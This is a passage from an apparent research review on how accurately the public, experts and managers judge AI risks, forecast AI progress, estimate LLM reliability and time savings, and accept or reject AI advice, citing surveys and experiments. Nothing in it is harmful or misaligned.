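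People did better at connecting a failure with its consequences. Li and colleagues used the same failure mode, poor common-sense reasoning, in the recipe scenario and a trivia quiz scenario. Participants foresaw injury in the recipe scenario and misconceptions or wasted time in the quiz scenario. They generally named similar consequences whether or not they had read about the failure. This fits the older evidence that people can judge the severity of a harm reasonably well even when they don't know how often it happens.

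The likelihood ratings are hard to interpret. Most participants thought the failures were likely, but in an earlier questionnaire by Tolsdorf and colleagues, which described risks more abstractly, people considered most of the risks unlikely. Li and colleagues think concrete stories make risks easier to believe. The wording could matter just as much, because "very likely to happen in the real world" doesn't specify a unit, and a failure that occurs once in a million uses could fit that description if the system has enough users.

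### More worried, but giving lower odds

Probability questions avoid this problem by specifying the event and the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June 2026. One question was how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 35% among the public, 62% among the experts and 70% among the superforecasters.

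So the public, which found AI riskier in Brauner and colleagues' survey, gave about half the odds of a major accident that the superforecasters did. The two surveys took place three years apart with different people, which could explain some of the reversal. But a similar split shows up within the panel, where the superforecasters gave the highest odds of a major accident and were also the most hopeful about AI. In the previous wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42.0% of the public.

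These answers are consistent if people take "risk" on a rating scale to mean something other than probability, as Brauner and colleagues' data suggest they do. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between ratings of likelihood and risk was only 0.15 for the public, too weak to distinguish from zero, and 0.04 for experts. People rated the destruction of humanity as fairly risky but more unlikely than likely, so they seem to have been rating how bad it would be.

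The panel's question also sets a fairly low threshold for harm, since a single plane crash can kill more than 50 people. The panel's forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. An expert who expects AI to help run power grids and hospitals for the next 25 years might think one such accident close to inevitable and still want the technology, much as people accept cars. Someone else might put the chance of the same accident at one in three and find that intolerable. In a survey, that person would report more worry than the expert despite giving lower odds.

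The long deadline could also pull the public's figure down, because people may underestimate how much small yearly chances build up over the 24.5 years from mid-2026 to the end of 2050. If the chance is the same every year, the public's 35% corresponds to about 1.7% a year, the experts' 62% to 3.9% and the superforecasters' 70% to 4.8%. Someone who had 4% a year in mind but didn't compound it correctly could easily give an answer well below 62%, though whether people did this is a guess.

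The experts' answers are at least consistent with each other. They thought that if the event ever happened, it had an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies an overall probability of about 31% by then. A constant 3.9% chance per year also gives 31% by the end of 2035.

Expectations about AI progress probably matter more. The panel also forecast when AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. People who expect AI to stay weak for longer should expect it to do less damage. The experts' own forecasts depend heavily on progress. They put the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Comparing the public's odds with the experts' under the same progress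 scenario would show how much of the gap comes from different expectations about progress.

People can agree on a forecast and still disagree about how much protection it calls for. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the median respondent in every group they surveyed, including the public, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. But experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

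Non-experts' estimates of AI risk can also change quickly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event where Soares argued that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. The event, which lasted about an hour, included counterarguments and audience questions. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from around 50% to around 70%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

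AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The tenfold difference doesn't fairly compare laypeople with experts, because the audience chose to attend, picked from seven ranges instead of writing a number, and had to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. There was also no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, a probability that changes this much in an hour isn't a firm estimate, and a minister's estimate could presumably change as much after a persuasive briefing.

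### How far experts disagree

Treating expert medians as the right answer would be a mistake. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the same scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

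Assuming no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability, and they warn against concluding from these figures that the chance of one or more catastrophes is at least 85%. That calculation treats the 18 risks as independent, but the same events could easily fall under several headings.

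These figures are hard to reconcile with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who gave a 62% chance of a major AI accident by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031 of harm from AI of any kind, with a threshold of only 50 deaths or $100 billion. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a single kind of risk over about the same period, for harm that is mostly much worse.

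Some of the difference comes from definitions. The Delphi study counted losses that build up gradually and harms to democracy or privacy, but the panel's question required a single event with deaths or damage. The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, for example, the average for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, but the median was 5%. Much of the difference, though, probably comes from who answered. The Delphi participants were specialists in AI risk, some had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts and that nobody has tested their accuracy as forecasters.

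The study also gives a range for each average, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. That range describes only the uncertainty about the average, and individual answers differed much more. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, particularly for risks without a historical record.

The experts also disagreed on priorities. When every expert picked the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth in this vote but twentieth in the severity ratings. Experts don't agree on how much people's misplaced trust in AI matters compared with other dangers.

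They agreed much more about responsibility. They thought the people who use AI, or are affected by its decisions, are the most vulnerable to its risks, but that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI bear most of the responsibility for addressing those risks. Similarly, 48.9% of Li and colleagues' participants named regulators or government bodies as responsible for addressing AI's harms, 46.7% named AI companies and only 11.6% named users, although users often end up giving the approval.

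### Forecasts scored against events

Only outcomes can settle which group is more accurate, and a few are now in. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They were rewarded for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The institute describes the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

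A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which is like being at the 3rd percentile instead of the 50th. This is the clearest evidence so far that laypeople forecast this kind of question less accurately, although it doesn't measure their errors in percentage points. It also doesn't show that specialist knowledge made the difference, because the specialists were about as accurate as the superforecasters, most of whom are not specialists in the subjects they forecast. The best and worst groups within the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Practice, effort and the tournament's rewards may explain much of the public's deficit.

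Everyone in the tournament forecast AI progress poorly. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the results AI systems actually achieved on four tests.

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

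If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, these averages give Brier scores of about 0.58 for the specialists and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. But four questions about the same trend are closer to one question, so the scores are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they appear. The forecasters also weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They greatly overestimated how far the price of green hydrogen would fall and how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air.

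Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the existing trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters across the 38 questions. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both methods. In the same way, a manager can score well by calling every system safe when only one in a hundred fails. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. That median was probably a little better than assuming no change but not better than extending the trend.

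The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their views about long-term dangers, including human extinction, and found correlations that were all close to zero. So short-run accuracy, at least on these questions, is no basis for choosing between the worried experts and the sceptical ones.

### Underestimating progress again

The panel's more recent forecasts look set to repeat the error about AI progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete at a given success rate. This length, called the "time horizon", is based on how long the tasks take human experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on April 20, 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the longest by the end of the year were 3.4 hours among the experts, 3.5 among the superforecasters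 and 3 among the public.

On May 8, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, the public's forecast for the end of the year was already too low. The experts' forecast was only 18 minutes above METR's figure and the superforecasters' only 24 minutes above it, with more than seven months left in the year, so both were very likely too low as well.

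The forecasts for the eight-hour mark make the error clearer. The experts expected the time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, which is log₂(3.4/1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. They expected the growth from 3.4 to 8 hours, also about 1.2 doublings, to take four years.

| Group | End of 2026 | Year of reaching 8 hours | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
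|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 1.7 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 8 years |

All three groups' forecasts implied that progress would slow sharply after the end of the year, the public's most strongly. Group medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other, and eight-hour tasks could prove harder in some new way. But if the time horizon kept doubling every seven months from METR's May figure, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. Extending the trend did well in the 2022 tournament, and it is more likely to be accurate here too.

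The public's 35% estimate for a major AI accident may be too low, because the public expects the slowest AI progress and even those who expected faster progress have underestimated it. This underestimation is weaker evidence about the experts' 62% estimate, since more capable AI could also be better at preventing accidents.

Laypeople expect more of AI than experts do on some questions about capabilities. In Brauner and colleagues' study, the German public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would independently write scientific articles within ten years (44.0 against 18.5) and that it would be more intelligent than humans (17.6 against −5.9).

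### What nobody has scored

All of this is quite different from the judgment that a sign-off requires. The 38 scored questions were about test results, energy technology, weapons and similar developments. A hospital manager needs to know how often one triage model will go wrong in one department, and someone could be excellent at either kind of question and poor at the other. The tournament's main lesson about AI was that people underestimate its progress, but this doesn't indicate whether a manager is likely to overestimate or underestimate the risk. A manager who underestimates AI might expect too many failures from a good model, or might fail to foresee the new uses that staff will find for it.

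Few forecasting questions about AI harm will be answered soon, and those few are about total harm. The panel's experts forecast that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Both forecasts can be compared with the FBI's 2026 total, but that total will include losses from crimes that had nothing to do with AI.

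A clearly worded forecasting question can still resolve in a way that surprises people. The panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models were already out, though many people would call it a restriction on safety grounds. A manager's prediction that a triage model "won't cause serious problems" leaves far more room for argument than the panel's question did.

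A direct test would be to ask the manager, before deployment, what percentage of emergencies the model will under-triage in its first six months. The hospital would then review its records and compare the actual percentage with the forecast. With enough managers and systems, researchers could measure calibration and discrimination for the decisions that sign-off involves.

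## Experiments on estimating how often an AI is right

Forecasts about a whole system take months or years to check. Experimenters can work faster by showing people one AI answer at a time, asking for the probability that it is correct, and comparing these estimates with whether each answer was correct. With a few dozen estimates from each person, they can measure calibration and discrimination.

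### Judging single answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how often an AI is right. They tested three large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words.

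The researchers first measured the model's confidence in its answers. An LLM produces text by giving a probability to each possible next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers could therefore read off the probability it gave to A, B, C or D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and read off the probability of "true". They then had the model write an explanation of each answer. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's explanations, without seeing its probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

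To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues grouped the estimates into bands and averaged the gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right. Suppose someone gives half of the answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60% of them are. They give the other half a 50% chance, and 50% are right. The gaps are 30 and 0 percentage points, so the calibration error is 15 points, or 0.15. Their measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

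| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's own | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | People, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | The model's own | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | People, default explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
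| GPT-4o | The model's own | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | People, default explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, people did worse than each of the three models on both measures. Steyvers and colleagues call these differences the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. On the multiple-choice questions, people's poor calibration came mainly from overestimating the models. The calibration gap nearly closed with GPT-4o (0.165 against 0.141), but the discrimination gap was wider than with the other two models, and people could hardly tell GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones.

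Some of the overestimation may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a spread of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant who expected 85% would have looked overconfident despite being right about GPT-4o's usual performance. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, the model whose accuracy people misjudged most, because it scored about 50% on both the full set and the selected questions.

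Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. In a second set of experiments, 179 of the participants read explanations of three lengths. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words. Discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest. A detailed rationale from a triage model might likewise reassure a nurse whether or not the model is right about the patient.

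### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The same experiments varied how sure the explanation sounded, with openings such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure". People's estimates followed the wording closely. Steyvers and colleagues therefore worked out what would happen if the wording depended on the model's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, an explanation would start with "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "I am somewhat sure" when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "I am sure" when it was higher.

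The researchers tested this rule by filtering existing responses, not by having people use a system that followed it. Different participants had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers kept the responses where the wording fit the rule and dropped the others. The matched-wording rows in the table show that both measures improved for all three models, and that with GPT-4o people's calibration error fell below the model's own.

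These figures are somewhat too favorable, because the researchers picked the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649. Both are still better than with the default explanations, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than it appears in the table.

Better estimates did not lead to better answers. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make their answers more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. By contrast, a nurse who doubts a triage model's advice can examine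 the patient again or call a doctor.

All three models are now well out of date, and the calibration results could be very different with newer ones. If people keep giving answers an 85% chance of being right while a model's accuracy rises from 55% to 95%, they go from 30 points overconfident to 10 points underconfident. They might not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

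The wording rule also works only if the model's own confidence is informative. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, most of them newer, to state how likely their answers were to be right. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. On a test of predicting people's age at death, the calibration error averaged 0.037 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.150 for ordinary chat models. So the rule might work better with reasoning models, though the study had no human judges and its models are no longer the latest either.

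### Learning from a run of answers

Regular users see many answers from the same assistant, which might teach them how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", usually an LLM, instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true.

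In the first four conversations, the LLM was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

| Experiment | Participant's confidence on the last question | Feedback | Switched: LLM always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: always wrong |
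|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | High, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | High, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | High | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People who got feedback relied less on an LLM that had been wrong, but without feedback the LLM's record made no detectable difference (the ten-point gap in the fourth row could easily be due to chance). The first two experiments took place at different times, but the third assigned people to feedback at random and found the same pattern. It also tested one-line hints without any reasoning, which changed fewer minds than conversations did (17% against 42%). The fourth experiment added human advisors, who were less persuasive than the LLM and were hardly helped by a good record.

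Trust in the LLM was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with it in the first conversation switched to its answer, before they had any evidence of its accuracy. Feedback mostly lowered this trust when the LLM did badly.

Switching doesn't directly measure how reliable participants thought the LLM advisor was, but they also rated afterwards how often it had said something wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, where participants had feedback, the average ratings were 3.0 for the LLM that was always right, 4.6 for the one that was right half the time and 5.6 for the one that was always wrong. In the second experiment, without feedback, the averages were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0, so participants noticed some errors but couldn't tell an LLM that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong. In the third experiment, the ratings reflected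 the LLM's record only when participants had feedback. These ratings can't be used to calculate a calibration score, because a 4 on this scale doesn't correspond to any percentage.

The design also made the LLMs unusually hard to tell apart. Participants were highly confident about all of the first four questions but had got two of them wrong. An LLM that was always right therefore agreed with them twice and disagreed twice, and so did one that was always wrong. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* and an AI with probability *a* on a two-way decision, and their errors are independent. They will agree with probability

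*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

When a person's own accuracy, *h*, is 0.5, they will agree with the AI half the time however accurate it is. But a nurse who is right 90% of the time about whether a patient needs admission would agree with a 95% accurate model in 86% of cases, and with a 70% accurate model in only 66%. Domain professionals may therefore be able to judge a model's accuracy without feedback, provided they know their own accuracy and don't make the same mistakes as the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have prevented this kind of learning.

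Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when their answer was correct. In a pooled analysis of the LLM conversations, the predicted chance of talking someone out of a correct answer fell from 82% when they were 50% confident to 60% when they were 90% confident. For people who started with a wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that people find tricky, and a nurse's confident judgments about patients are surely more accurate.

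An LLM instructed to mislead is also a harsher test than an ordinary assistant that makes occasional mistakes. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so people with more at stake might have been more careful.

### Guessing how an AI will do on other tasks

Someone who approves a general-purpose assistant can try it on only a few of the tasks staff will give it, and has to guess how it will do on the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to make such guesses the human generalisation function. It takes one observed answer and gives a belief about how the AI would do on a different question.

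To measure how people generalise from one of an LLM's answers to another, researchers asked people how likely the LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how it had answered a second question and asked for a new estimate of the first. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second made no difference to the estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change it. BERT, an older language model, could partly predict these changes from the text of the questions, which suggests that people generalise in fairly consistent ways.

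This affects how well an AI performs in use, because people choose what to use it for. Vafa and colleagues write the performance of a model *f* as

Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *h* is the share of uses that go to question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A model with more correct answers can still score lower if people give it the wrong questions.

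In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. Users of the first model soon see its limits and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. Users of the second see it solve multivariable problems and assume it can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it is right 67% of the time. The second model is more capable than the first but makes more errors in use.

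Vafa and colleagues predicted what people would believe about real LLMs and found something similar. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but could do worse than smaller ones when mistakes had serious consequences, because people became overconfident in these models after a short interaction.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied how people seem to assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. On this assumption, a success on a hard task or a failure on an easy one is strong evidence about the AI's overall ability. Participants in their lab experiments did make this assumption, which distorted their expectations in predictable ways and could lead them to choose poorly about whether to use the AI.

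The rule works well for people. A doctor who can diagnose a rare tropical disease can almost certainly recognise a broken wrist. It can go badly wrong with an AI, as in this made-up comparison of two triage models on 100 patients:

| | Correct on 10 puzzling cases | Correct on 90 routine cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 72 | 19 |
| Model B | 5 | 86 | 9 |

A manager who tried both models on the puzzling cases would choose A, assuming it was even better at routine ones, and would get twice as many errors as with B. Someone who happened to see one of B's four errors on routine cases could just as easily reject B as hopeless. Trying each model on a large enough random sample of the department's own patients would avoid both mistakes.

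Real models make such slips. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 sometimes had to argue for the correct answer to a question about shrinking the Earth to the size of a billiard ball. Its arguments were otherwise sound, but it repeatedly gave Mount Everest's height at that scale as around 0.15 mm instead of 0.04 mm. The same error from a person might mean they don't understand scale at all, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-5 doesn't.

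People also seem to judge an AI's mistakes by how human they look. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users lost more trust in the AI when its unhelpful answers were less like what a person might have said, even though these answers were no less informative than the other unhelpful ones. This could mislead a manager, since a model with human-like errors may be no more accurate than one whose errors look absurd.

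### Exposure and conspicuous errors

Research on automated alarms and decision aids long predates chatbots, and it usually finds the opposite of what Steyvers and colleagues found. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is. One explanation is that they expect it to be flawless, so they give heavy weight to each error they see.

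The two findings may be compatible. In many experiments with alarms and decision aids, people soon find out when the automation was wrong, while someone reading a fluent explanation of an unfamiliar subject usually doesn't. This difference would also fit Jones and colleagues' results, where trust in the LLM began high and fell when feedback exposed its errors.

If so, estimates should depend on how noticeable the errors are as well as how many there are. Hospital staff see over-triage at once, when a patient with a sprained ankle arrives in the resuscitation room, but may never learn of under-triage. They could easily come to trust a model that misses emergencies over one that raises too many alarms.

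The cause of an AI's errors may also affect how people judge it. In *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use*, Short (2026) had people decide whether to close a school because of expected snow. The automated forecast was sometimes wrong because snowfall is hard to predict in one experiment, and because of the algorithm itself in the other. The type of error affected both how people used the forecast and what they thought of it. A manager estimating a failure rate should count both types, although only faults in the algorithm are a reason to expect a better product to be much more accurate.

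More exposure to a system should help people notice its errors, but this effect is hard to separate from the effect of how conspicuous the errors are. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) therefore varied both. Exposure is also less useful if the system changes. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used decision aids that started out 75% or 90% reliable and could become 5 or 10 percentage points less reliable without warning.

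Changes of that size are hard to detect even for someone who counts every error. If an aid falls from 90% to 85% reliability, the expected number of errors in 20 cases rises from two to three. The worse aid has a 40% chance of making two errors or fewer, and so looking no worse than before. Over 100 cases, it still has about a 10% chance of making ten or fewer. A nurse who sees ten patients a shift would need about ten shifts to have a good chance of noticing the change, and would have to recognise every error.

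### Estimating the time an AI saves

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found that people make large errors when estimating how much time a chatbot saves on small tasks, such as adding two numbers or summarising a short passage. Their three studies had 2,691 participants. People made these errors even though time should be easier to judge than accuracy, because users experience it directly. The errors matter because the case for buying an AI system often rests on the time it will save.

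In the second study, one sample predicted how long the tasks would take and another did them, either alone or with a chatbot.

| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Using AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People were roughly right about how long they would take alone, but thought AI would be twice as fast as it was. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than they had predicted for the whole task. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower.

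Experience with the chatbot didn't correct the error. In the third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two more easy ones. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it was faster on average.

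Yu and colleagues have fairly thin evidence for their conclusion that using AI made people's beliefs about speed less accurate. They measured agreement with a statement instead of asking for an estimate in seconds. They also compared the AI users with people who had just worked alone, and working alone may have improved people's beliefs while using AI left them unchanged. Either way, trying the chatbot didn't teach people how long the task would have taken without it. A hospital that wants to know how much time a triage model saves should therefore also time some shifts without the model.

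### Whether experts do better

None of these experiments with language models compared AI specialists with non-experts, so they can't show whether specialists would give better estimates. The little evidence available is about people who know the subject of the questions, and most of it relies on how they rate their own knowledge.

Steyvers and colleagues found no clear benefit from knowing the topic. With GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right had a discrimination score of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, and almost the same calibration error. Jones and colleagues' participants gave more accurate answers in subjects they said they knew, but they were no harder to talk out of those answers. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade.

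Few of these people were experts, though. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, the typical participant expected to get between 30% and 45% of the questions right, where guessing would get 25%. Only 3% of the expertise ratings in Jones and colleagues' study were "advanced". A physicist would presumably catch an error in a physics explanation that all of these participants missed.

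Professionals can still misjudge how AI affects their own work. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which AI assistance slowed professional software developers by 19%, contrary to expectations. The tools have improved a lot since then, so AI may no longer slow developers down, but the developers in the study misjudged its effect even though they knew their work well.

AI specialists might do better for different reasons. They are more likely to know that success on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on easy ones, and they would be quicker to ask for results on a representative sample. They can also often measure a model's confidence. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people who read the explanations did, with scores of around 0.75 against 0.6. Much of specialists' advantage may therefore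 come from better measurements, which non-experts could also use.

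## Experiments on accepting and rejecting AI advice

Someone who believes an AI is right 85% of the time still has to decide whether to accept a particular answer. Experiments on taking advice measure these decisions by counting how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

### From cockpits to clinics

Research on automation bias began in aviation. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Participants without the computer did better at monitoring. Those who had it made omission errors, missing events it didn't flag, and commission errors, following its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted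 them.

In medicine, a 2012 review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician has the right answer, consults a decision aid and changes to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative consultation rate of 6% to 11% in the medical studies it reviewed.

Algorithm aversion became a research topic in 2015, when Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even though it did better than humans. Algorithm aversion can be as dangerous as automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner,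 but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Most experiments now use the same three steps. A participant gives a first answer, receives advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and then gives a final answer. On a yes-or-no question, the informative cases are those where the advice contradicts the first answer:

| First answer | Advice | If the person switches | If the person doesn't switch |
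|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Commission error | Wrong advice correctly rejected |
| Wrong | Right | Mistake corrected | Possible algorithm aversion |

This design may understate commission errors because people answer before they see the advice. Someone signing off on an AI's output usually sees the output first. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, a review of studies on AI assistance, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report that people rely on a recommendation more when they see it before forming their own view.

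### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants used features such as wing shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then got advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, which the researchers described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training.

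Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on quiz questions, exposure to the subject and experience with the technology. People with the lowest scores switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

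The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than this suggests. The percentages count every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one. The average participant had also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to defer to almost any trained adviser.

The fall to 16% is also partly an extrapolation. Horowitz and Kahn fitted a curve in which a background score of *B* changes the log-odds of switching by

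1.289*B* − 1.547*B*²

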